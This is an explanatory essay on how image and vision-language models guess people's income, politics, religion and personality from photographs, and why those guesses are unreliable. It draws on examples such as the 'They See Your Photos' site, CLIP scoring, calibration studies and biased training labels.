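# How image models infer lifestyle, interests and identity from appearance, and why the inferences are unreliable

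## Guessing who someone is from a photograph

An image model is an AI system that takes a picture as input and returns labels, scores or text about it. Older systems mostly named objects, such as a dog or a traffic light. Current ones, including chatbots that accept photographs, write whole paragraphs, and when a person appears in the picture, those paragraphs often include claims that the picture doesn't show. A model will readily guess a stranger's income bracket, religion, hobbies and temperament from one snapshot. Some of these guesses are right, but many rest on associations between how people look and how they live that can be false, or true only of some other group of people.

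Anyone can observe this on the website They See Your Photos. Ente, which sells encrypted photo storage in competition with Google Photos, launched the site on 3 December 2024, according to Product Hunt's *They See Your Photos* (2024). The site sends each picture a visitor uploads to Google's computer-vision service and returns a description of about three paragraphs. According to PetaPixel's *This Website Reveals What Google’s AI Can Learn From Your Photos* (2024), Ente's founder, Vishnu Mohandas, had left Google in 2020 over its reported work on military drone footage. He was struggling to explain to a general audience why they should rethink their reliance on Google Photos, and an intern suggested showing them. The site is therefore partly an advertisement, and Ente writes the instructions sent to the model with each picture. A plain request for a caption would probably produce less speculation.

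One picture Mohandas tried was a family selfie taken outside an Indonesian temple, PetaPixel reports. The model identified the watch on his wife's wrist as a Casio F-91W. Mohandas told Wired that the model's text then associated the watch with Islamic extremists. Geeks Are Sexy's *Discover What Google's AI Knows About Your Photos* (2024) reports that his team adjusted the prompts to keep the results from getting too dark.

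The Casio F-91W was already associated with extremism in the US military's assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, which WikiLeaks released in 2011. The assessments mentioned the watch nearly 150 times, according to KPBS's *At Guantanamo, Big Threats Found In Small Clues* (2011). According to one footnote, graduates of al-Qaeda's explosives training in Afghanistan received the watch. Other footnotes mentioned more than 600 of the watches in a safe house in Karachi. An 18-page guide for interrogators listed the Casio as a threat indicator. Yet the watch sold for as little as $9.99, and almost every street market in South Asia stocked Casios. The file on one Libyan prisoner, Muhammad al-Rimi, never specifically linked him to explosives, but analysts still gave his watch as a reason to interrogate him further. Google's model presumably learned from text that included accounts of this episode.

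By 2026 the site was returning far more personal material. *THEYSEEYOURPHOTOS Your photos reveal a lot of private information* (usonian, 2026), a post on the American political forum Democratic Underground, reproduces the full result for a picture of a man in his 40s at an office desk with a large bowl of shrimp. The output described him as a heterosexual Democrat of Ashkenazi Jewish descent with an income of $80,000 to $120,000. It listed his interests as napping, watching television, lying, cheating and stealing. It also attributed low self-esteem to him and proposed advertisements for baldness remedies, therapy and diet plans. The poster shared the result to ridicule it and did not name the man. The poster also suspected that the program sometimes recognises a face and uses information it already has about that person, so the example is a poor guide to how the model handles a stranger,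 though it is a fair sample of the categories the site fills in.

The answers also change from one run to the next. In *Their emotions are a carefully constructed facade*, the critic Horning ran one of the site's sample pictures, a family with children, twice. Both runs described the family as white, probably Christian and probably Republican, with an income of roughly $70,000 to $150,000 a year. The first run described their emotions as a desperate attempt to hide "the emptiness within", while the second described the same faces as content and warm. Horning noticed that both descriptions were worded with complete certainty. The income estimate was the same both times, but that doesn't show it was correct, because a model can repeat a wrong answer.

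### What a picture can support

A photograph supports some statements about a person much better than others. "She is wearing a red coat" is an observation, because anyone with the picture can check it and correct a model that calls the coat orange. If a woman is standing in a hospital ward in a nurse's uniform, "she works as a nurse" is an inference with good evidence behind it. She might be an actor on a film set, but nurses wear uniforms so that people can recognize their job, and hospitals control who wears one on a ward. A person making the guess can point to those reasons. Whether she is kind, how she votes and whether she loves jazz are unobservable attributes, meaning facts about a person that even a sharper photograph would not show.

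A single output usually mixes all of these. In Hackaday's *See What They See in Your Photos* (2024), a writer uploaded a picture of himself in a forest. The output correctly described a green and yellow checked shirt over a striped one. It also suggested that the photograph was posed, citing the strong colours and the focus on the subject, and the writer confirmed this. It then took the shirt as a sign of a "casual or outdoorsy lifestyle", placed him in the middle to lower-middle class, and read his being alone in the frame as a sign of "an individualistic or solitary experience". The last inference is very weak, since most portraits show one person. The writer cheerfully accepted the guess about class because his shirt implied he had no Ferrari in the garage, but this is weak support for the guess, since hardly anyone owns one.

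Whether a guess is well founded depends more on what the photograph shows than on the topic. Most photographs contain no evidence of a person's politics, but a picture of someone handing out campaign leaflets is fairly good evidence. The same is true of hobbies. The blogger at Geeks Are Sexy tried a photograph with no people in it, only a 3D printer and shelves of Marvel and Star Wars collectibles, and the output suggested an owner who liked gaming, pop culture and possibly 3D printing. The blogger had used the printer to make several of the helmets, so the picture showed both the tools and the products of the hobby. The same output was more careful about money, describing the owner's economic status as hard to define from the image alone, though it also suggested a taste for higher-end collectibles.

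Some details that a model seems to infer from a picture come from data the camera stored in the file. The text about the shelves also gave the phone model and the time, 1:38 in the afternoon, both from that data. Location can be revealed the same way. In a long thread from April 2026 on frontpage, a site that mirrors the programmers' forum Hacker News, users tried They See Your Photos on themselves. One received a correct location and nothing else while the vision service was overloaded. Buildings and plants are also evidence of where a photograph was taken, and another user who had stripped out the stored data still got place guesses that ranged from fairly good to astonishing.

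Guesses about unobservable attributes are harder to assess, partly because they appear alongside correct descriptions of visible details. A model's skill at identifying objects and places is very little evidence that it can infer character, but a reader who sees it get the shirt, the watch and the opera house in Oslo right has some reason to trust what it says next about self-control. Several of the Hacker News users were impressed by the location and then found the politics, income or temperament wrong. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes called the site's accounts "laughably wrong", including the one that described him as conservative, unadventurous and keen to avoid exercise. These reports don't establish an error rate, because people are more likely to post about funny mistakes. A few users did report good guesses about character, though one of them then tried more pictures of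 himself and in many cases got the opposite traits.

### Cues, stereotypes and spurious correlations

A cue is a visible feature that a model or a person uses to guess an attribute. The watch was a cue, and so was the katana that one Hacker News user carried in a Halloween photograph. The site described him as an atheist interested in crime and vandalism, and suggested advertisements for black-market weapons. An Australian reported that a red shirt was enough for the site to label the wearer a Labor supporter.

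Many cues rely on stereotypes, which are widely shared beliefs, true or not, that people who look a certain way have certain attributes. Some stereotypes have no statistical basis. A person who relies on one that does will guess better than chance across a crowd but still misjudge many people in it. A model that has learned stereotypes from what people write has no automatic way to distinguish the two kinds.

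A spurious correlation is a link between cue and attribute that holds in the data a model learned from but fails for the people it is used on. For example, the Casio F-91W and al-Qaeda often appear together in documents about Guantánamo because the military wrote those documents about men it already suspected. Nobody compiled similar files on shoppers who bought the watch for its price, so the association fails when applied to a family on holiday in Indonesia. Human officials may make the same mistake. In The National's *My watch is 'the sign of al Qa'eda'*, a bearded columnist in a leather jacket blames his F-91W, not quite seriously, for the questioning he gets at almost every border.

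When an attribute is rare, a guess based on a real link can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a population of one billion adults includes 10,000 militants, that every militant wears the watch, and that ten million people wear it in total. A randomly chosen adult then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a militant, and a randomly chosen wearer has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The wearer is 100 times as likely to be a militant, but an accusation based on the watch would still be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

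The frequency of an attribute in the population is its base rate. When an attribute is common, guesses about it can seem more skillful than they are. The site labeled a gay man and his male partner both heterosexual. Another user in the thread pointed out that this guess is usually right because most people are heterosexual. A program that gave every photograph that label without analyzing any of them would score high but provide no information about the people in them.

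### The person and the stranger's opinion

Checking a guess requires the ground truth, the real value of the attribute. This is usually what the person reports, though some attributes are on record. For example, a user in the Democratic Underground thread uploaded a photograph of George McGovern, and the output suggested that he might align with the Republican party. His real affiliation is not in doubt, because he was the Democratic candidate for US president in 1972.

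Suppose a hundred people who do not recognise McGovern see the same photograph, and seventy of them say he is a Republican. Each person's answer is a first impression, a judgement that strangers make from a face or photograph. The term usually refers to judgements of character, such as honesty or warmth, but the same logic applies to guesses about politics. A model that answers "Republican" would match the majority's guess but be wrong about McGovern's politics. It would be scored as correct only if the tester had recorded the majority's guess, rather than his actual politics, as the right answer.

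Predicting how strangers will rate someone's photograph and predicting what that person is like are different tasks, and reports of a model's accuracy can easily blur them. A model trained on strangers' ratings learns to predict those ratings, and may do so extremely well. How much its predictions reveal about the people in the photographs depends on whether the strangers were right, which has to be measured separately. If a model's honesty scores correlate at 0.8 with strangers' ratings of honesty (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), a tester who checked nothing else would call the model excellent. But if those ratings correlate at only 0.1 with how honestly the people behave, and the model picks up nothing about honesty beyond what the ratings contain, its scores correlate with actual behaviour at about 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08.

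One Hacker News commenter wrote that the site's sample pictures got "a reasonable approximation of what I'd profile them as too", but that the results for the commenter's own pictures were plainly wrong. The commenter could judge the sample results only against their own impressions, but knew the truth about their own pictures. Another user found that the site had put his income at about a third of the real figure, and added that the lower figure better fitted the stereotype of someone like him.

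Predicting what strangers will think of someone is a legitimate aim. A person choosing a portrait for a job application may want to know how it will strike people, and Horning can imagine users treating the site like a spell checker for how they present themselves. Strangers' ratings are also far easier to collect than facts about the person, since a researcher needs only the pictures and some willing raters. But it becomes a problem when someone treats a predicted impression as a fact about the person. Geeks Are Sexy reports Mohandas's own warning that psychological profiles mined from photo archives could one day influence advertising and employment decisions.

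Physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face or body, treats the impression someone's appearance gives as a fact about them. Greek authors wrote treatises on it, and the Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater made it fashionable across Europe with essays first published in German in 1772. His harshest critic, the scientist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, objected that behaviour was a better guide to character than features. In the nineteenth century the Italian army doctor Cesare Lombroso applied the idea to criminology. He believed that born criminals were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution and could be recognised by large jaws, low foreheads or handle-shaped ears. He relied heavily on the post-mortem of one Calabrian thief, whose skull had a hollow that reminded him of an ape's. In England, Francis Galton superimposed photographs of violent criminals to find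 their common type, but the composite looked more respectable than any of the individual faces. Physiognomy lost its standing towards the end of the century, along with phrenology, the reading of bumps on the skull. Scholars now class it as a pseudoscience that also supported scientific racism. Popular belief in it persisted, and since the 2010s some researchers have tested the idea again using machine learning and large collections of photographs, reporting that faces do carry some information about sexuality and politics.

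## How an image model produces an account of a person

Most of the systems that make claims about people in photographs are vision-language models, image models that link pictures with text. The two main designs are contrastive models, which score how well captions supplied by the user fit a picture, and chatbots that accept photographs and write their own text. Neither design has a built-in step that checks whether a claim about a person is true.

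### Scoring captions against a picture

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is a vector, which can be imagined as an arrow. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together so that a picture's arrow would point in nearly the same direction as its own caption's arrow and away from those of other captions. The captions came from the internet, so the words people attach to pictures of one another affect where the arrows point.

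To test a portrait for honesty, a user might supply the captions "a photo of an honest person" and "a photo of a dishonest person". The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each caption's vector. This is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, which CLIP learned during training and which its developers capped at 100. Finally, a function called the softmax turns the results into shares that sum to one:

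share of label A = e^(s × a) / (e^(s × a) + e^(s × b) + …)

Here a and b are the similarities for labels A and B, s is the scale factor, and e is about 2.718.

Suppose the similarities are 0.26 for "honest" and 0.23 for "dishonest". Multiplied by a scale of 100, they become 26 and 23. The difference is 3, so "honest" gets about 20 times (e³) the share of "dishonest". That is about 20/21 of the total, which the program displays as "honest: 95%".

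The 95% is a share relative to the other caption, not the probability that the person is honest. The softmax depends only on the difference between the similarities, so values of 0.06 and 0.03 would also give 95%, even though neither caption would fit the picture well. A photograph of a teapot would also get two shares that sum to one. If the user adds a third caption, "a photo of a person", with a similarity of 0.27, it takes about 72%, and "honest" drops from 95% to about 27%. With a scale of 10 instead of 100, the original pair would give "honest" only 57%. Training set the scale to help match captions with pictures and used no measurements of anyone's honesty.

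Radford and colleagues saw the same effect with real photographs. They had CLIP classify faces using a list of labels that included crime-related and non-human ones. Of the children aged three to nine, 35.0% received one of those labels. When they added the label "child" to the list, the figure fell to 4.3%. The original list had no label that suited a young face, and the softmax divides all of the probability among the available labels even when none of them fits.

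Raw similarity scores also differ between groups when the caption names no trait. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, ran CLIP on 18,000 computer-generated faces. The neutral caption "a photo of a person" scored higher for Asian women and lower for Black men than for the other groups, so the researchers subtracted the neutral score from each trait's score. After this correction, a broader smile raised the scores for positive traits and lowered those for negative ones, much as it does with human judges. Changes in lighting, however, moved positive and negative traits up and down together, with a correlation of 0.93. This is hard to interpret as a judgement of character, because better lighting can't make a face both more honest and more dishonest. The researchers suggest that lighting affects how easily the model can process the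 face.

### Writing one token at a time

A chatbot also starts with an image encoder. In the standard design, described in *Vision Inference Former* (2026), the encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small network called a connector converts these into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model takes in the converted picture and the user's prompt, then writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as CLIP does with its own candidates.

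The probability of a whole reply, with tokens t₁ to tₙ, is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | image, prompt) = P(t₁ | image, prompt) × P(t₂ | t₁, image, prompt) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, image, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) describes a kind of training in which developers adjust the model to make this product as large as possible for the answers in their training set. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, says that when the program is in use, it either takes the most probable token at each step or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Random draws probably explain why Horning got two different accounts of the same family from They See Your Photos.

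All the probabilities in the formula are conditional on the prompt, so the prompt has a large effect on what the model claims about a person. If a user uploads a portrait and asks for a description, the reply will probably not mention politics, because captions of portraits rarely do. If the user asks "What are this person's political views?", words like "liberal" and "conservative" become much more probable, because such questions are usually followed by answers. Suppose, for illustration, that "liberal" now has a probability of 50%, "conservative" 30%, and refusals 20% in total. The model will name a position in four runs out of five, although the photograph contains no more evidence about politics than before. The photograph may influence which position the model names, but the model names one mainly because of the prompt.

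Further training can strengthen this tendency to guess. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it to give replies that people rate highly or that score well on tests. Suppose each test question has four options, and the model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, which means saying that the picture does not contain enough evidence to tell. A random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so a model trained on such scores learns to guess. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that most evaluations of vision-language models encourage guessing by assuming that every question has an answer. Human raters can have a similar effect if they prefer a full, specific reply to a cautious one.

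Training can also make a model more likely to decline to answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied models given additional training to decline questions that the picture could not answer. The models declined much more often, but in some replies they declined and then attempted an answer anyway.

### How the question shapes the answer

Researchers who study these judgements often use forced choice, in which the model must pick from a short list. *StylisticBias* (2026) presents 25 such scenarios, each with two descriptors, such as "insecure" and "confident". Forced choice makes answers easy to compare across models and pictures and can reveal a consistent tendency over many pictures, but it can't show whether the model would have called anyone insecure without being asked.

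A prompt may also ask for a stereotype outright. One prompt in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) shows two edited versions of a photograph and asks which person seems more likely to have a higher income. It tells the model to answer with a single letter and to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that answers "A" is following an instruction to predict a first impression, so its answer is weak evidence that it would describe person A as rich in an ordinary caption.

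Some tests let the model decline to guess. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models 1,505 cropped faces and asked, for example, whether a person who worked in aviation was more likely to be a pilot or a flight attendant, with "Cannot tell" as a third option. Even with that option, Llama-3.2-Vision assigned a role or status 99.0% of the time on questions like this, compared with 5.4% for Ovis2.5.

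A higher multiple-choice score did not guarantee fewer biased free-text replies. InternVL3 gave the answer the evidence supported on 88.1% of the multiple-choice questions, but an automated judge flagged 10.0% of its free-text replies as biased. GPT-5.2 gave the supported answer on 77.1%, and the judge flagged 1.8% of its free-text replies. Some of the free-text questions encouraged biased replies, such as one asking what concerns a recruiter could perceive about the candidate, so ordinary requests would probably produce fewer.

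An open-ended request for a description leaves the choice of details to the model. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared such requests with other formats, using 700 photographs of people in seven occupations. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined multiple-choice questions about income, education, politics and religion at least 98.8% of the time. But all three answered yes-or-no questions about which of two people earned more or had more education, and all three wrote detailed descriptions of the same pictures. Although the set contained equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, "doctor" appeared mainly in descriptions of men and "nurse" in descriptions of women across the models. A developer who tested only the multiple-choice questions would have found almost nothing wrong. These are older models, and newer ones may decline different requests.

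Open questions do not always bring out more bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same text-only questions to three small models in several formats. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three on multiple choice and the least biased when it could answer freely, partly because free answers more often amounted to "unknown". The program that sorted the free answers also counted irrelevant replies as "unknown", so some of the improvement may come from the scoring. Even so, a ranking of models from one format may not hold in another.

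Suresh and colleagues asked models the same unanswerable questions about the same pictures, with and without a sentence instructing them to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. Adding the instruction raised refusals by between 19 and 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on where the instruction went. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more often when the instruction came after the question, and InternVL3-8B when it came before.

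Madhusudhan and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in larger models, using science questions they had made unanswerable, for example by hiding part of a diagram. Under a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of these questions and GPT-5 on 4.9%. When the prompt also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, the figures rose to 26.6% and 39.0%. None of the questions concerned a person's character or beliefs, but the results show that the prompt strongly affects how often a model guesses.

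### How one guess leads to the next

In form-filling, a model is given a list of headings and asked to write an entry under each. The results from They See Your Photos look much like a completed form, with entries for income, religion, politics and interests. A blank after "Religion:" prompts the model to name a religion even more strongly than a question does. The entries also influence one another.

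Huang and colleagues tested this with a form that had 20 attributes, including race, occupation, religion, hobbies and personality type. They filled in five at random, turned the form into an image, and asked models to complete it. The form had no photograph, so the models had only the text to go on. For people in creative jobs, the models tended to choose painting as the hobby and INFP, a type from a popular personality questionnaire, as the personality type. They also linked Buddhism predominantly with Asian people.

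To find such links, the researchers compared how often a model chose each answer overall with how often it chose that answer when another attribute had a particular value. They found 370 strong links. Some were reasonable, such as the link between being under 18 and being a student, so the researchers asked human raters to judge which were socially biased. The researchers also rotated the order of the attributes, because the text a language model generates depends on the text before it.

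When a model describes a photograph, each token after the first depends on the tokens before it, including the model's own guesses. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a man in a paint-spattered shirt and assigns "artist" a probability of 55% and "decorator" 45%. In one run it writes "artist", which makes a liberal outlook, an irregular income and a love of galleries more likely to follow. In another it writes "decorator" and produces different politics and hobbies. Both accounts will read as coherent, and they may not mention that the two jobs had similar probabilities. The model can write a correction later, but in ordinary generation it can't go back and change a token.

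Readers may mistake this coherence for accuracy. The model may have inferred both the man's politics and his hobbies from its guess about his job, so the fact that they fit together adds no evidence. Matching accounts from five people who knew him would be some evidence if each person gave theirs separately. A longer profile is also less likely to be entirely correct. If each of five claims has a 70% chance of being true when the earlier ones are true, the whole profile has only about a 17% chance of being correct (0.7⁵).

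### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, it generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text. It may write "90%" because similar answers usually come with a high number. It does not ordinarily count how often similar guesses were right.

A model's confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this for a range of vision-language models in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by stated confidence and found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They averaged these gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. The result is called the expected calibration error, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated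 model.

On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 43.0% right with a calibration error of 0.535. Since most of the models were overconfident almost throughout, this implies an average stated confidence of roughly 96%. OpenAI's o3, which can use images in its reasoning, got 56.0% right with an error of 0.111, so severe overconfidence isn't inevitable. But good calibration on mathematics problems with known answers is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when it guesses a stranger's religion.

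A model's stated confidence can also stay high when the picture is nearly useless. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small models to identify food in 100 photographs, with four options for each, and then degraded the pictures. When the photographs were very dark, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

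Ferdous also recorded the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens in its answers. On badly blurred pictures, these probabilities were much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, though the model made only seven errors on those pictures. On the very dark pictures, the probabilities barely fell. For a guess about religion, a high token probability might mean only that the word often follows "Religion:".

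One possible reason for the overconfidence is that a single confidence score covers both what the model detected in the picture and what it inferred from it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that expectations from language can mask uncertainty about the image, and it trains models to report separate scores for perception and reasoning. This can reduce calibration error, but a low error can be misleading. A model that is right 80% of the time on one type of question could report 80% confidence for every answer and look well calibrated, without indicating which answers were wrong.

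In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in models trained with that method. One model had a low calibration error of 0.081, but its confidence rose slightly when the researchers hid its reasoning from it. They also examined how confidence changed after models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" partway through a problem. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which had not had the extra training, confidence changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 78.5% of these phrases.

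## Where the associations between looks and lives come from

Image models learn most of their associations from pictures that people chose to post and the captions that accompany them. Few people post pictures of routine tasks such as doing their tax returns, and caption writers mention what seems worth mentioning. A model trained on these pictures and captions learns how often a word accompanies a look, which can differ a great deal from how often people with that look have the attribute the word describes.

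### How true captions can mislead

Suppose a town has 1,000 people with tattoos and 1,000 without, and 100 people in each group are musicians. Everyone posts one captioned picture. The word "musician" appears in the captions of 50 tattooed musicians, perhaps because more of their pictures come from concerts, but only 10 untattooed ones, and in no other captions. The word therefore accompanies 5% of the pictures of tattooed people and 1% of the others, a fivefold difference, even though musicians are equally common in both groups.

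The link comes from the second term in this product:

share of pictures with the word = share of people with the attribute × share of those people whose captions mention it

For the tattooed group this is 10% × 50% = 5%, and for the other group it is 10% × 10% = 1%. A model receives only the result, which would also be 5% if only 50 of the tattooed people were musicians and all their captions mentioned it. So even though no caption in the example is false, the model can't distinguish a common attribute from a frequently mentioned one.

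Search engines select pictures too. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) examines ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that its makers found through search engines. The pictures labelled "beekeeper" mostly show people with bees, although beekeepers also do ordinary things such as shopping. The researchers point out that a search for Bahamians will favour people in traditional costume, because those pictures are the most distinctive.

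### First impressions in CLIP

If captions partly reflect their writers' first impressions of the people pictured, a model trained on those captions should learn those impressions too. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 CLIP models for this, using 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness. Because the faces don't belong to real people, there is no ground truth about their honesty, and the study could measure only whether the models agreed with the raters.

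For each face, the researchers took its similarity to "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and subtracted its similarity to "a photo of someone who is devious". They then correlated the models' ranking of the faces with the human ranking. They repeated this with suitable captions for the other attributes.

The more the human raters agreed about an attribute, the better the models reproduced their ratings, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.76 in each of the three model families. The researchers conclude that a model learns a bias to the extent that a society shares it. That is plausible, since a look and a word that many writers connect will often appear together, while one writer's private prejudice will have little effect. But the 34 attributes include visible ones, such as gender and a happy expression, on which raters agree because they can see the answer. A model could learn those without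 learning anyone's prejudice. Disagreement among raters also makes their average less reliable, which limits how closely any model can match it.

The effect of dataset size is easier to isolate, because 27 of the models came from one project that had trained the same three designs on datasets of three sizes. The number of picture-caption pairs predicted how closely a model matched human ratings, while the size of the model itself did not. Wolfe and colleagues report these average correlations with the human ratings:

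| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The study's main claim is that human-like impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only in models trained on the largest dataset. The figures support this for trustworthiness but not for sexuality, where the correlation was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset and rose with more data. Agreement about who looks liberal fell, if anything, so larger datasets don't bring every impression of an unobservable attribute closer to the human one. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Among the nine trained on the most data, the best reached 0.59 for trustworthiness.

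Training on larger datasets also brought the models' links between attributes closer to those made by human raters, though some differences remained. Human raters tended to find the same faces trustworthy and cute, whereas the CLIP model that the researchers studied in the most detail linked trustworthiness with looking smart and happy.

### What later work found in the captions

Wolfe and colleagues compared models with people. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) instead counted the words in the captions of a public dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs, which developers have used to train CLIP models. Their software found the people in the images and labelled the perceived gender and race of about 200 million of them.

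The researchers took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it and calculated what share of the accompanying pictures showed women, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes or neither. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. In a straight-line fit, the share of pictures showing women explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, depending on which test pictures they used. This is good evidence that simple co-occurrence accounts for most of the gender bias, although nobody retrained a model on altered captions to confirm it. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

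Girrbach and colleagues also collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. People the software labelled Middle Eastern made up about three times as large a share of these pictures as of the dataset overall. The share of Black people was 51% higher than expected, and the share of white people 22% lower. Because the pictures were selected by caption, the person shown may be a detective or a victim. The race labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the software.

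Associations inside a model can affect what its users see. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the associations inside models such as CLIP with the same models' results when matching pictures to text. It found strong evidence that biases in the associations carry over into the results, but it did not establish that one causes the other.

Some associations are hard to explain by how often words and looks occur together. In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had four models match faces with captions such as "A talented person from Kenya." One of the models, BLIP-2, chose Bhutan for 81% of South Asian faces when the caption described a smart person and for 99% when it described a lazy person. The researchers describe results like these as stereotyping, but the trait seems to have mattered much less than a link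 between South Asian faces and Bhutan, a country of fewer than a million people.

### Labels that record opinions

Other training data come from people paid to label pictures or videos, and some of their labels are guesses about character. The best-known example is ChaLearn First Impressions, released in 2016, which contains 10,000 YouTube clips of people talking to a camera, averaging about 15 seconds each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched two clips at a time and chose which speaker seemed, for example, friendlier or better organised. About 2,500 workers took part, according to *Explaining First Impressions* (2018).

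The dataset's makers converted these choices into scores between 0 and 1 for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used a standard model for paired comparisons, which gives each speaker a score and applies the softmax to two speakers' scores to get the chance that a worker chooses one over the other. They found the scores that best fit all the choices, then rescaled them.

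Papers that use the dataset often call these scores ground truth, but *Enhancing Apparent Personality Trait Analysis with Cross-Modal Embeddings* (2024) acknowledges that the scores record only first impressions. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) points out that each score belongs to a clip, so one person can have several different "ground truth" personalities. This variation makes sense for impressions, which change with the lighting and the topic, but not for personality traits, which are supposed to be fairly stable.

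In *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020), Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues re-examined the workers' original choices. Workers tended to prefer whichever of two speakers another program had rated more attractive, especially when the gap was large. They usually judged older men more conscientious than younger ones, but among women they mostly favoured the younger. When a Black speaker was paired with a white one, workers chose the white speaker slightly more often on every trait.

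The workers also chose which speaker they would invite to a job interview. *Explaining First Impressions* reports that the trait scores explained 91% of the variation in the interview scores. The workers may have weighed the five traits to make this choice, but it seems at least as likely that one general impression guided all their answers. A model trained on these labels would learn which speakers appealed to the workers, but its scores would be called conscientiousness or openness.

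Some datasets instead ask the speakers to describe themselves. *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2022) tests models on one of these, UDIVA, but cautions that its self-reports are hard to verify and that short clips may not reveal a long-term trait.

ImageNet's makers took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words whose nouns include thousands of words for people. They searched the web for each noun and paid Mechanical Turk workers to confirm that the pictures matched. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to the results. Their paper *Excavating AI* lists categories such as "hypocrite", "failure" and "bad person". A picture of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob", and one of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

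The two also trained a model, ImageNet Roulette, on the person categories alone and let the public upload pictures to it. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*, one user reports that it labelled Joe Biden a "grinner", which describes something visible, but the politician Andrew Yang a "Buddhist", which does not.

Yang and colleagues, whose team included some of ImageNet's makers, suggest that several workers might confirm a picture of a snob because people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a particular thing. The team reviewed 2,832 person categories and judged 1,593 offensive or too sensitive to use. They then asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239. Only 158 scored 4 or more, and "hobbyist" scored 1.20.

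A model can still appear to recognise such categories. The team trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories, where random guessing would match the label 0.7% of the time. The classifier matched it for 63.8% of pictures in the categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% in the others. These figures measure only agreement with ImageNet's labels. In the category "ancient", meant for people who lived in ancient times, the classifier scored 89%, largely because many of the pictures showed old artefacts. A high score on a category that pictures can't show may mean that its pictures all follow one stereotype.

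Fewer models learned these labels than the publicity might suggest. Most work with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) objects that Crawford and Paglen treat very different datasets as if they were alike. ImageNet Roulette shows what happens when a developer trains a model on labels like "snob", but it is weak evidence about models trained without them.

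### Shortcuts and amplification

A model may also rely on the wrong part of a picture. In shortcut learning, a model comes to depend on a spurious correlation. It gets the right answers in training by using a feature that merely accompanies the thing it should recognise, then fails on pictures where one appears without the other.

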